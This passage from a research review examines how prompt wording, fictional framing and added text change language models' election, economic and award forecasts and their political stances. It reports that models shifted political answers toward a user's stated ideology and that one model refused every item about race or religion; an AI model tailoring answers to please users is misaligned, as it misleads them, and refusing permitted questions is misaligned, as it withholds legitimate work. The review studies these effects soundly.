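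In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) paid respondents for correct answers and, in some cases, for "don't know" answers too. Payment for correct answers alone cut the gap between the parties' answers by slightly more than half, and adding payment for "don't know" cut it further. Some confident partisan answers had therefore come from people who were aware that they didn't know, and for whom "don't know" was the more candid answer. A method that gets more forecasts out of reluctant respondents may make their answers less candid.

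Researchers still disagree about how much of the partisan gap comes from insincere answers. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports on a study in the *American Journal of Political Science* whose findings pointed to genuine differences in belief. Both views may be partly right, because paying respondents left much of the gap in place.

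Sincere bias seems to play a larger part in forecasts. Everyone in the 2020 election experiment could earn a bonus for being right, yet 82% of Trump's supporters and 86% of Biden's predicted that their own candidate would win. The bonus was only a dollar, but Forsythe et al. (1999) also found signs of wishful thinking among traders in election markets, who lose money when they are wrong. If people truly believe that their candidate will win, more candid answers won't be more accurate forecasts.

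### What may carry over to language models

Language models learn from text written by people, including political scenarios, partisan commentary and novels about elections, so they may have picked up some of the same habits. The inconsistent answers that Filbry and colleagues got from models in separate chats resemble the Istanbul result, in which separate groups saw the two versions. But the causes may differ. Someone who pictures Carter taking the oath of office may find a Carter victory easier to imagine afterwards. For a language model, a scene about a Democratic victory is text in the prompt that can change the probability of every later token. The scene might change the model's forecast more than imagining it would change a person's, or hardly at all if the prompt also contains recent polls.

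Passing the classic tests wouldn't show that a model is free of the conjunction error either. The error is famous, and a model may avoid it on the original problems because its training text included the solutions, then make it on a new question about a Senate race.

The findings about partisan display are the least likely to transfer to language models. A partisan may enjoy making the other side look bad but give up that pleasure for two dollars. There is no reason to expect a promised bonus to work the same way on a chatbot that declines to forecast an election. A prompt can also ask for accuracy, but none of the 38 prompts in the main experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues significantly improved it.

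Researchers could adapt Carroll's design to test whether writing fiction distorts a model's forecast or only makes the model more likely to state it. They could have a model write a scene in which Democrats win the Senate and then ask for its forecast, and do the same in a new chat with a Republican win. If fiction only makes the model more likely to answer, the two forecasts should agree, apart from ordinary variation between runs. If the imagined result influences the estimate, each forecast should lean towards the party that won in the scene, as the students' forecasts did in 1976.

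## Experiments comparing direct forecasts with stories set in the future

The idea that stories improve a model's forecasts comes largely from a 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models that ChatGPT then used. Their training data stopped in September 2021, so they had to forecast the events of 2022, whose outcomes the researchers already knew. In *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), Pham and Cunningham tested forecasts of the 2022 Oscars with a direct question and a narrative prompt. The direct question listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The narrative prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony while the presenter reads out the same nominees and announces the winner. Two research assistants together put each prompt to each model 100 times. The table shows the share of replies that named the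 real winner.

| Award | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Supporting Actor | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Best Actor | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Best Supporting Actress | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Best Actress | 0% | 0% | 13% | 42% |
| Best Picture | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

Random guessing would be right 20% of the time for the acting awards, which had five nominees each, and 10% for Best Picture, which had ten. GPT-4 beat those rates for every award when it wrote stories, but often didn't when it answered directly.

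But these figures count a refusal, or a list of several names, as a miss. Of GPT-3.5's 100 direct answers about Best Actor, 55 listed several names, 28 made no pick, and 17 named Will Smith, who won. Its stories did not give Smith the award 20 times in 100. The stories therefore produced many more usable answers, but every direct answer that named only one person was correct.

GPT-4 shows both effects. Asked directly about Best Actor, it named Smith 19 times and Denzel Washington seven times, and otherwise listed several names or declined to answer. Smith therefore got 73% of its single-name answers, far more than the 19% in the table. For Best Actress, Jessica Chastain got about 22% of the direct answers, excluding refusals, and 42% of the stories. For this award, the story seems to have changed GPT-4's forecast as well as how often it gave one.

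Asking for a story didn't always improve the forecast. For Best Actress, GPT-3.5 picked Kristen Stewart in 68% of its direct answers and Olivia Colman in 69% of its stories, but neither won. J. K. Simmons won Best Supporting Actor in 83 of its 100 stories, and Troy Kotsur, the actual winner, in two. When most of a model's stories end the same way, that may only reflect a bias in the model.

### Inflation according to Jerome Powell

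Pham and Cunningham also asked for US inflation and unemployment. Both models refused the direct question in every trial, so these results can show only that the stories produced forecasts, not that those forecasts were better than direct ones. The figures requested also differed. In the direct question, Pham and Cunningham asked for inflation, unemployment and economic growth by the middle of 2022, while in the stories a speaker read out inflation and unemployment for each month.

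The choice of speaker made a large difference. GPT-4's monthly inflation figures were mostly wrong when an unnamed economist lectured to undergraduates. When the speaker was Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, its unemployment figures followed the real decline closely, but its inflation figures were less impressive. Their range included the rate American consumers expected at the time, but in eight of the months only outlying stories reached the actual rate. The range was also wide. For October 2021, a month after the training data ended, the middle 90% of stories ran from 2.5% to 6.25%.

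In another version, the prompt first explained that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. A smaller supply of oil and gas should raise prices, so a forecaster who learned this would probably raise the inflation forecast. Instead, the inflation figures in the speech GPT-4 wrote for Powell were lower than before and further from the truth. The unemployment figures seem to have become less accurate too. A true and relevant fact should have helped if the model had been working forward from information about the economy. Perhaps the mention of war changed the kind of speech that the model predicted Powell would give.

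### One correct forecast, repeated a hundred times

All of these results come from five awards and two economic series. Repeating a prompt 100 times shows how consistently a model gives an answer, but it doesn't add events, so GPT-4's 100 correct stories about Best Supporting Actor count as one correct forecast. The results also depend on the prompt. Replacing an economist with Powell changed mostly poor figures into mostly plausible ones, and a different scene for the Oscars stories might have produced better or worse forecasts than a family watching television.

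The models may also have seen some of the results. Pham and Cunningham tested this by asking about things nobody could have predicted in September 2021, such as winning lottery numbers and the last four teams in the 2022 college basketball tournament. Both models failed on all of them in both formats, which makes a large leak unlikely. A small leak is harder to exclude, because a few stray pages from 2022 might easily mention the Best Actor award. Will Smith had slapped a presenter on stage that night, and the incident was reported around the world.

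In May 2024, Pham and Cunningham repeated the experiment with an updated GPT-4 whose training data included the results. They take its higher accuracy as a sign that the 2023 answers were real predictions. This argument is reasonable for Best Picture, where the share of correct stories rose from 18% to 100%, and for Best Actress, where it rose from 42% to 100%. It is inconclusive for the other three awards, because the 2023 stories were already right at least 97% of the time.

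By the time of the repeat, GPT-4's training data should have included *CODA*'s Best Picture win. The model named *CODA* as the winner in 100% of its stories but in only 2% of its answers to the direct question. The direct question asked for a prediction and told the model to consider "the buzz around the nominees", which may have led it to write as if the ceremony were still to come. Because a narrative prompt can beat a direct question by a huge margin even when no forecasting is involved, the same pattern in 2023 is weak evidence that stories make a model better at forecasting.

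GPT-3.5 had also been updated, with data up to January 2022, before the ceremony. It named Smith every time in both formats and Chastain in 52% of direct answers and 53% of stories, so stories no longer had an advantage for these two awards.

### Twelve models on the same questions

In July 2025, Lu compared stories and direct forecasts on a much larger set of events, using 464 Metaculus questions split into a main set of 334 and a held-out set of 130. The main set included 112 political questions, such as when Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would debate, and the held-out set included 46.

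A search service found and summarised up to 30 news articles for each question, and Lu gave the models these summaries in both conditions. For the held-out questions, the service collected the articles on the day each question opened, so they could not include later news that might give away the answer. Every model forecast each question five times, and the scores below are based on the median forecast.

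The narrative prompt asked for a film script set the day after the event was due. In the script, the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss whether the event happened and mention the probability their models had given it. Lu scored that probability. In the Oscars experiment, by contrast, each story gave only a winner, so the researchers had to count how many stories ended with each one.

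Across all subjects in the main set, 11 of the 12 models forecast worse with the story prompt than with the direct prompt. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o3, worsened from a Brier score of 0.1352 to 0.1985. The 12 models' scores worsened by 0.04 on average, more than with the worst of the 38 prompts that Schoenegger and colleagues tested. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which improved slightly from 0.1923 to 0.1871.

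Lu also gives scores by subject, but appears to have swapped o3-pro's rows for direct forecasts and stories. The average of a model's subject scores, weighted by the number of questions in each subject, should equal its overall score. For o3-pro, the row labeled direct averages 0.2033, which is its overall score for stories, and the row labeled stories averages 0.1386, which is its overall score for direct forecasts. The table below switches them back. Without this correction, o3-pro would seem to forecast politics much better in stories than directly.

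| Model | Politics, direct | Politics, story | Change | Change on held-out political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (corrected) | 0.1170 | 0.1655 | +0.0485 | +0.0425 |
| o3 | 0.1199 | 0.1471 | +0.0272 | +0.0275 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.1283 | 0.1411 | +0.0128 | +0.0170 |
| o4-mini | 0.1380 | 0.1499 | +0.0119 | +0.0444 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.1611 | 0.2286 | +0.0675 | +0.0878 |
| GPT-4o | 0.1688 | 0.1600 | −0.0088 | +0.0391 |
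| DeepSeek R1 | 0.1782 | 0.2106 | +0.0324 | +0.0456 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.1799 | 0.2922 | +0.1123 | +0.1037 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1815 | 0.2429 | +0.0614 | +0.0605 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.1874 | 0.1571 | −0.0303 | +0.0255 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1968 | 0.1861 | −0.0107 | −0.0051 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2956 | 0.3462 | +0.0506 | +0.0303 |
| Average | 0.1710 | 0.2023 | +0.0312 | +0.0432 |

A plus sign means the model's forecasts were less accurate in the story. Claude 3.6 Sonnet is Lu's name for the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the main set, nine of the 12 models gave worse political forecasts in the story. DeepSeek v3 did worse than it would have by answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The comparison is slightly less reliable for the two DeepSeek models because they left nine questions about China and Taiwan unanswered.

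GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-32B were the three models that did better in the story. On the held-out political questions, only Qwen3-32B still did better, by a very small amount, and the other 11 models lost accuracy.

The political result for any one model is uncertain. Lu gives standard errors for the overall scores, but not for politics alone. If scores on political questions vary about as much as scores on the others, the standard error of o3's change in politics is roughly 0.04, which is larger than the change itself. This estimate treats o3's scores in the two formats as independent. Comparing them question by question would probably give a smaller standard error, because a hard question tends to be hard in both formats.

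The agreement between models is more convincing. If stories made no difference and each model were independently as likely to do better as worse, nine or more of the 12 would do worse about 7% of the time, and 11 or more about 0.3% of the time. But the models all read the same articles about the same events, so their results aren't independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than these percentages suggest. The best evidence that stories make forecasts worse is that the loss appeared on both sets of political questions and was, if anything, larger on the cleaner set.

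### Was politics a special case?

On the main set, stories reduced accuracy much less in politics than in economics. Scores worsened by about 0.03 on average in politics and about 0.09 in economics, where every model did worse with stories. o3's economics score worsened from 0.1353 to 0.2937.

One possible reason is the form of the economic questions. Lu notes that they often split a single figure into ranges, with separate questions on whether inflation will be below 2%, between 2% and 3%, and so on. At most one of these can come true. When a model writes a script in which two experts discuss an event, it may tend to write that the event happened, which would cause errors on most of the ranges.

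The contrast disappears on the held-out questions, where the average loss was about 0.035 in economics and 0.043 in politics. That set had only 34 economic questions, so the result doesn't show that politics is the worse subject for stories, but it is a reason not to rely on politics being safer.

Comparing Brier scores between subjects is risky. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a study of 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, warns that a difference in raw scores between categories need not mean a difference in calibration. Some subjects have more predictable questions. Looking at the change within each subject, as above, removes only part of this problem, because vague answers do less harm to the score of a model that is already close to 50% on a subject.

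The Oscars results don't necessarily conflict with Lu's either. Lu's closest match is the arts and recreation category, where the average loss on the main set was under 0.01 and seven of the 12 models did better in the story. That category had only 16 questions, so the result might be chance, but it is consistent with stories harming forecasts less for some kinds of event than for others.

### What else changed between the two prompts

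Lu concludes that fictional framing may significantly reduce accuracy. The experiment shows that this particular script prompt was worse than this particular direct prompt, but the two differ in many ways besides fiction:

| | Direct prompt | Narrative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Get the best possible Brier score | Write a film script |
| Length | No stated limit | Under 150 words |
| Method | Start from how often similar events happen, weigh arguments on both sides, double-check | Use the background and news to inform the script |
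| Forecaster | A superforecaster with a strong record | Silver and Tetlock, whose models are never wrong |
| Point of view | Today | The day after the event was due |
| Answer | A range, then the most likely figure | "Yes" with a figure above 50%, or "no" with a figure below 50% |

The length limit may matter a lot. A language model that writes out its reasoning can use each step when it writes the next, and 150 words of dialogue leave little space for that. Six of the models (o3, o3-pro, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1 and, by default, the two Qwen models) reason in separate text before they begin their reply, so the limit should affect them less. On the political questions in the main set, they lost an average of 0.013, compared with 0.049 for the other six. On the held-out political questions, the averages were 0.030 and 0.056. The groups are small and the models in them are quite different, but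 the pattern is consistent with lack of room to reason causing part of the loss. It probably didn't cause all of it, because o3 and o3-pro still did worse in both sets.

The superforecasting advice in the direct prompt is a less likely cause. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared models' forecasts with and without a prompt that structured their reasoning, and found no significant difference in Brier score for any model. Removing such advice should therefore do little harm, as long as the model can still reason in its own way.

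Dialogue itself does not seem to be the problem. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that had the model simulate a dialogue, which worsened its Brier score by 0.009, and another that had it simulate a debate, which improved the score by 0.003. Neither change was statistically significant. These conversations were a way of thinking through the question, whereas characters in a story set after the event already know the answer.

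### Experts who are never wrong

In the prompt, Lu writes that the experts' models are "NEVER wrong on any topic" and also that the event may not occur. Lu asks for a probability that reflects what the experts could have known from the news, but places them in a scene where the outcome is settled. A writer could deal with this conflict by choosing an outcome and having the experts boast about how sure they had been.

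Suppose a model correctly estimates a probability of 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected Brier score of 0.21. If the model always writes the likelier ending and the experts claim 95%, the expected score worsens to 0.2725. The expected score of the overconfident Senate forecast worsened in the same way.

If the model instead varies its endings in line with the odds, 30% of its stories will have the experts claim 5%. A single story then has an expected score of

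0.7 × 0.2725 + 0.3 × [0.21 + (0.05 − 0.70)²] ≈ 0.38

The model's estimate is perfect in all three cases, so the loss comes entirely from the storytelling. It grows when the model varies its endings sensibly. This loss is a serious problem for anyone trying to infer a forecast from a single story.

Lu's results suggest that this happened only mildly, if at all, since the average loss was only about 0.04. The five repeated forecasts show a slight sign of it. If stories swing between confident endings, averaging the five forecasts should work better than taking their median. In the main set, averaging improved the story scores by about 0.005 and the direct scores by about 0.002, a difference too small to prove much.

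The two Claude models made the opposite error. In stories they were severely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that in fact happened about 80% of the time. On events like these, the underconfidence costs

(0.80 − 0.50)² = 0.09

in expected Brier score. It's strange that experts described as infallible should be so unsure, and Lu's prompt practically invites the reverse. Perhaps these models took seriously the instruction to stick to what the experts could have known, and had no space to work out anything better than a coin toss. The calibration results cover all subjects together, so the pattern in politics might be different. The direct forecasts of o3 and o3-pro were closer to perfect calibration than those of other models, but their stories were about as badly calibrated as the rest.

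The required form of the answer may also have produced errors that have nothing to do with judgement. A character who says "No, our models had it at 90%" could easily mean a 90% chance that the event would not happen. Lu's prompt tries to prevent this by requiring a figure below 50% after a "no", but a model may not always obey. If the final forecast for one question in 20 came out as 90% when the script meant 10%, and none of those events happened, the average score would rise by

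0.05 × (0.9² − 0.1²) = 0.04

which is as large as the whole average loss. Using the median of five forecasts gives some protection, because an occasional slip wouldn't move it far. A model that habitually phrased its answer the wrong way round would still suffer.

All 12 models got the same two prompts. In Metaculus' *analysis of automated prompt engineering for forecasting*, the best prompts for GPT-4.1 also worked well on two other OpenAI models, but not on Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek R1, a finding the researchers call tentative. If it is right, Lu's script prompt may have suited some companies' models better than others. In politics, DeepSeek v3 and the two Claude models had the three largest losses on the main set, while OpenAI's models mostly lost less. A different script might have changed that order.

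Researchers could separate these causes by changing one row of the table at a time. They could limit the direct answer to 150 words, or let the model reason at length before it writes the script. They could also drop the claim that the experts are infallible. Asking the model for its own probability, outside the fiction, after it finishes the story would show whether writing the story changed the estimate or only how the model reported it.

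### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on models released in 2026. Lu's newest model came out in June 2025, and forecasting systems have improved a great deal since. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that they let outside teams enter the ForecastBench competition using any tools, and that two of the entries outperformed every baseline model the organisers had set up. Lu's models, by contrast, had news summaries and a prompt, and could not search for more information or check their work.

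Lu's results give little basis for guessing how a current model would do. The models that forecast best when asked directly were not consistently the ones whose scores worsened least in the story. GPT-4.1's score worsened by about 0.01 in politics on the main set, while o3-pro's, which started out better, worsened by almost 0.05. That was more than the average model's loss, even though o3-pro could have worked out its estimate before writing the script and then had a character state it, as a newer model might.

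## Experiments that change the wording and keep the facts fixed

Several recent experiments come closer than Lu's to isolating a single change of wording. They swap a phrase, add a sentence or drop an instruction, and leave most of the prompt alone, but most of them measure something other than a forecast. Suppose Congress is considering a bill to tighten border controls. A user could ask a model for:

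- A probability: "How likely is Congress to pass the bill this year?"
- A stance: "Should Congress pass the bill?"
- A choice: "You advise a senator in a close race. Should she vote for the bill?"

The probability is the only one of these answers that can be checked against what happens. A loaded phrase could make a model evaluate the bill more negatively without changing its estimate of the bill's chances. The advice to the senator could change with either the evaluation or the estimate, since it depends on both what the senator wants and what is likely to happen.

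### Hearsay as evidence

The cleanest measurement of probabilities uses everyday scenes, not politics. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models the captions of up to 240 photographs and asked how likely a further statement about each scene was. Jhang then repeated the question with an added sentence that made the statement either more or less likely. The added sentence began with "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Jhang asked each question in a separate call, so the prompt never included the model's other answers.

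The measure is how far the probability moves, on average, in the direction that the new sentence supports. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the movements in percentage points were:

| | Supporting sentence | Undermining sentence | Average movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You learned" | +25.9 | −24.7 | 25.3 |
| "Someone said" | +23.3 | −16.5 | 19.9 |

Each average is half the distance between the two final answers. The model's starting estimate cancels out, so an odd first answer can't distort the result.

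Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and software. With "you learned", forecasts moved by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 points, depending on the configuration. Using "someone said" instead reduced that movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of them. The exceptions were gpt-oss-120b, whose 0.9-point reduction could easily be chance, and the small Qwen3.5-4B, whose forecasts moved slightly more with "someone said". Jhang had set five points in advance as the smallest difference of interest, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 8.9-point reduction was clearly larger than that. Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same 4.1-point reduction at low and high reasoning effort.

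But a forecaster should move less for hearsay, because it is weaker evidence. Take the law with a 21% chance of passing. Suppose its chance is 50% if the opposition leader backs it and 10% if she doesn't, and there is a 27.5% chance that she does. Learning that she backs it should raise the forecast by 29 points, to 50%. Now suppose there is only a rumour, of a kind that circulates in 80% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. The chance that she backs the law is then

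(0.275 × 0.8) / (0.275 × 0.8 + 0.725 × 0.2) ≈ 0.60

and the law's chance is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10, or about 34%. The rumour justifies a rise of 13 points, less than half as much as the fact.

In the 13 configurations, hearsay reduced the movement in the estimate by about 11% to 37%. In the example of the law, reductions of that size would be appropriate if the source were right about 88% to 97% of the time. That accuracy may be reasonable to assume for a remark about a photograph, but it would be generous for a political rumour. Jhang does not say whether the reductions are the right size, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the estimate. The difference between the two wordings is therefore not in itself a sign of distortion, and it might be too small for political news.

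It is harder to defend the reversals, in which a model moves its estimate the wrong way. Hearsay made these more likely in all seven configurations for which Jhang compares the rates. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate rose from 9.2% to 11.7%. One item about two college football players added the claim that the players were all 10 years old. Gemma 4 26B lowered its estimate from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated the claim as something learned, but raised it to 100% when "someone said" it. A reader who dismissed the claim as implausible would have left the estimate at 80%. Jhang suggests that the model may take "someone said" as a hint that the speaker has doubts.

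A user who tries each wording once would often miss these effects. When Jhang ran the same prompt twice, the two answers differed by an average of 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, a small model run locally. Qwen's framing gap is only 2.0 points, so it shows up only in the average over all 240 scenes.

The form of the answer sometimes mattered more than the source of the information. Jhang also asked for five weighted estimates instead of a single probability, and took their weighted average. This reduced the share of extreme answers (5% or below, or 95% or above) in every configuration. GPT-6.1 Sol's average movement fell by only 2.5 points, but for OLMo-2, another small model, it fell from 20.0 to 6.3, almost three times the effect of hearsay. A comparison of direct and hypothetical questions should therefore use the same answer format for both. The Oscars experiment,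 which compared direct answers with stories, didn't fully do this.

Jhang tested only one phrase for hearsay and didn't test suppositions such as "suppose that". The main experiment also left out the items most like political questions, which were about a person's race, ethnicity, nationality or religion. Jhang removed them after GPT-6.1 Sol refused every such item in a trial run.

### News that misleads

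Political news is full of claims about what may happen, so it could easily mislead a model that treats hearsay almost like fact. Karkar and Chopra asked four models 150 questions about events between January and July 2025. The models answered first from memory, and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. The experiment shows how extra text in a prompt can affect answers, though the snippets add information as well as changing the wording. The table gives the share of correct yes-or-no answers.

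| Model | Politics, no news | Politics, with news | Geopolitics, no news | Geopolitics, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68% | 64% | 84% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 68% | 84% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72% | 68% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 64% | 72% | 84% | 84% |

Each subject had 25 questions, so a change of four percentage points is a single question. The largest change was in geopolitics, where GPT-4.1 answered three fewer questions correctly. These results don't show that news reliably helps with political questions, which is odd because the snippets should have given the models information about events after their training data ended.

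One question was whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, a model correctly answered no, with 0.85 confidence. Given headlines from April and May that called a rise to 150% "likely", it answered yes, with 0.65 confidence. The headlines described a possible rise, but yes would have been correct only if the government had put the tariffs into effect by the deadline.

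Extra text can also change what a question seems to be about. Another question was about applications to MATS, an academic programme. Most of the snippets were about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model answered about the trucking show. A detailed political scenario could cause similar confusion, for instance by giving an invented bill the name of a real one.

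The accuracy figures are safer to use than the Brier scores that Karkar and Chopra report. They give GPT-4.1 a Brier score of 0.40 on geopolitics without news, alongside its 88% accuracy. If each probability fell on the same side of 50% as the answer that came with it, the worst possible score would be

0.88 × 0.5² + 0.12 × 1² = 0.34

Perhaps the scoring sometimes took a confident "no" for a high probability of "yes". Lu's script prompt ran the same risk.

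### Why accuracy can hold steady while answers move

A net change of one question in 25 doesn't mean that a model changed only one answer. It could have corrected six and spoiled five. The same thing can happen with probabilities. If a new wording moves a forecast from p to p + d, and the outcome is o, the Brier score for that question changes by

(p + d − o)² − (p − o)² = 2d(p − o) + d²

The first term is negative when the forecast moves towards the outcome and positive when it moves away, so positive and negative values can cancel over many questions. Suppose a model gives Democrats a 70% chance in one Senate race and 50% in another, and a different wording swaps the two figures. If Democrats win both races, the average score is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17 with either wording, although each forecast moved by 20 percentage points.

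The second term, d², never cancels, but it is small for modest changes. If the shift is arbitrary, as it was for the students who imagined a Carter or a Ford victory, a change of 10 points worsens the expected score by only 0.01.

A wording that pushed each forecast 10 points up or down at random would be hard to detect in the main experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, the largest test of prompt wording on forecasts described so far. Their figures imply a standard error of about 0.0055 for each prompt's effect on the Brier score. An effect would have to reach about 0.011 to be significant, and more after the correction for testing 37 prompts against the baseline. Their finding that almost no wording changed accuracy therefore does not rule out random shifts of that size.

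Some prompts changed how far forecasts were from 50% on average, with little change in accuracy. Forecasts averaged 13.4 points from 50% at baseline, 17.1 with a short superforecaster persona, and 11.9 with a warning against anchoring (sticking too closely to an initial figure). The Brier scores with these two prompts each differed from the baseline by only 0.001. The "Hypothetical Scenario Analysis" prompt raised the average distance to 14.7 points and improved the Brier score by 0.007, which was not statistically significant. Judging by its name, this prompt describes a way to reason about the question, so it is at best a rough substitute for labeling the question hypothetical.

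Refusals had little effect on these comparisons. The four models left between 0.8% and 4.3% of forecasts blank, and 38% of all refusals came from one prompt that told models to abstain if they couldn't forecast the question.

An average across mixed subjects could still hide an effect on political questions. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions had been political and a wording had worsened their scores by 0.03, as much as the worst prompts did overall. The average across all questions would have worsened by only 0.006, about one standard error. Schoenegger and colleagues give good evidence that clever wording rarely improves models' forecasts, but much weaker evidence that a political forecast stays the same when the wording changes.

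### Loaded terms and borrowed positions

Experiments on political stance use wording much closer to what a user might type about an election, but they don't measure forecasts. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. In one part of the experiment, they swapped contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", and left the rest of the question unchanged. They scored each answer on a five-point scale from one side of the issue to the other. The two sets of terms produced answers 0.74 points apart on average.

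The swap changed which side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each did so in at most 0.9%. Ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for little of GPT-6 Luna's figure, because its multiple-choice answers seldom contradicted each other when the researchers repeated a prompt. The average gap was 1.10 points for the war in Gaza and 1.01 for gun control, but only 0.28 for immigration.

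Macmillan-Scott and colleagues point out that "illegal" and "undocumented" don't mean exactly the same thing. "Illegal" asserts something that "undocumented" leaves open, so a small change in the answer could be a response to that difference in meaning.

This problem is worse in the part of the experiment that added a political premise to the question. For immigration, the premise might be that newcomers strain public services or that they help the economy grow. The average gap was 1.14 points, but in the multiple-choice version the models rated their agreement with separately written statements, and a person can consistently accept both of these premises. Suppose a model answers "agree" (4 out of 5) to a statement from each side. The scoring reverses the scale for one side, so the answers become 4 and 2, and the model appears to have moved two points without changing its view. A tendency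 to agree can't be the whole explanation, since eight of the ten models showed larger premise effects in free text. Free text has its own weakness, because a reply may simply discuss the premise.

The cleanest comparison kept the question identical and changed only a description of the user. Models gave more liberal answers when the description said the user was liberal, and more conservative answers when it said the user was conservative. The gap ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects. Even after repeated attempts, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of these prompts, and it failed more often when the description suggested a conservative user.

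If a model's forecasts followed the user's politics in the same way, that would be an error. The chance that Congress passes the border bill is the same for a liberal user and a conservative one, and hardly depends on whether the user types "undocumented" or "illegal". A model that adjusted its forecasts to suit the user would lean toward the outcome the user wants, much like the partisans who expected their own candidate to win in 2020. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues didn't test this, but they could do so by keeping the terms and the descriptions of users and asking whether the bill will pass instead of whether it should.

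### Dropping the word "pretend"

Some experiments on stance use a role prompt from the start. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 43 models vote on 1,221 bills that had come before Congress. Each prompt began with an instruction to pretend to be a member of the House of Representatives. Elsewhere in the study, the models answered as voters or Supreme Court justices. The researchers repeated the analysis without a role and described their main conclusions as "broadly robust" to the change.

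This is reassuring about a model's overall ideology, but less so about any single vote. The ideology estimate summarises hundreds of votes, so a model could switch sides on many bills and keep roughly the same overall position. Aldahoul and colleagues find that models that look moderate on average often hold strongly liberal positions on some topics and strongly conservative ones on others.

Cohen's kappa is a common way to measure agreement between two sets of individual answers. It subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

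κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a model casts the same vote with and without the role on 85% of bills, and chance would produce 50% agreement. Then κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. Researchers often regard a kappa of 0.70 as substantial agreement, yet dropping the role changes about one vote in seven. Some votes may change even when the wording doesn't, so this kappa needs to be compared with the kappa for repeated runs of the same prompt. When Aldahoul and colleagues repeated identical prompts, the median kappa (in a version for more than two sets of answers) was above 0.95, which would mean the same vote more than 97.5% of the time if chance agreement were 50%. A kappa of 0.70 between two wordings would then be evidence of a real framing effect.

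Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions they measure "role-conditioned", meaning that they apply to the model in a particular role, not in general. The positions also aren't forecasts, since a model that votes for a bill as an imaginary member of Congress hasn't predicted that Congress will pass it.

### Advice in a nuclear crisis

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise a government in 76 crises. The models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some prompts contained two extra sentences, one saying the crisis endangered the state's survival and one raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. With these sentences, DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 8.3 percentage points more often. The increase was 4.2 points for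 GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no significant change.

The sentences always appeared together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mentioning the state's survival from the effect of mentioning a strike. Mentioning a strike adds little information, because nuclear use is already on the list of options. But a threat to the state's survival is a new fact about the crisis and could reasonably change the advice.

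It could do so without changing any forecast. Suppose a rival will back down with probability p if the government threatens it. Success is worth G, and failure leads to an escalation that costs L. The threat is worthwhile if

pG > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

If G is 1 and L is 4, the threat is worth making only if the rival is more than 80% likely to back down. An adviser who puts the chance at 75% will recommend against it. If the state's survival is at stake and this doubles the value of success, the required chance falls to 4/6, or about 67%, and the same adviser will recommend the threat, even though the forecast is still 75%. DeepSeek's shift could have come from a similar change in the stakes, from a different estimate of how the rival would react, or from the word "nuclear" in the prompt. The recommendations alone don't show which explanation is right.

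The models' advice also varied widely across repeats of the same prompt. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 25% for DeepSeek. On 42% of the prompts, DeepSeek's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

Changing the country had a larger effect than changing the framing. Averaged across models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect accurate information about the countries. In a small follow-up sample, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Users who replace real politicians with invented ones to avoid a refusal may make the question less controversial, but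 they also remove information about those politicians that the model could use.

### Bets, realistic detail and what counts as real

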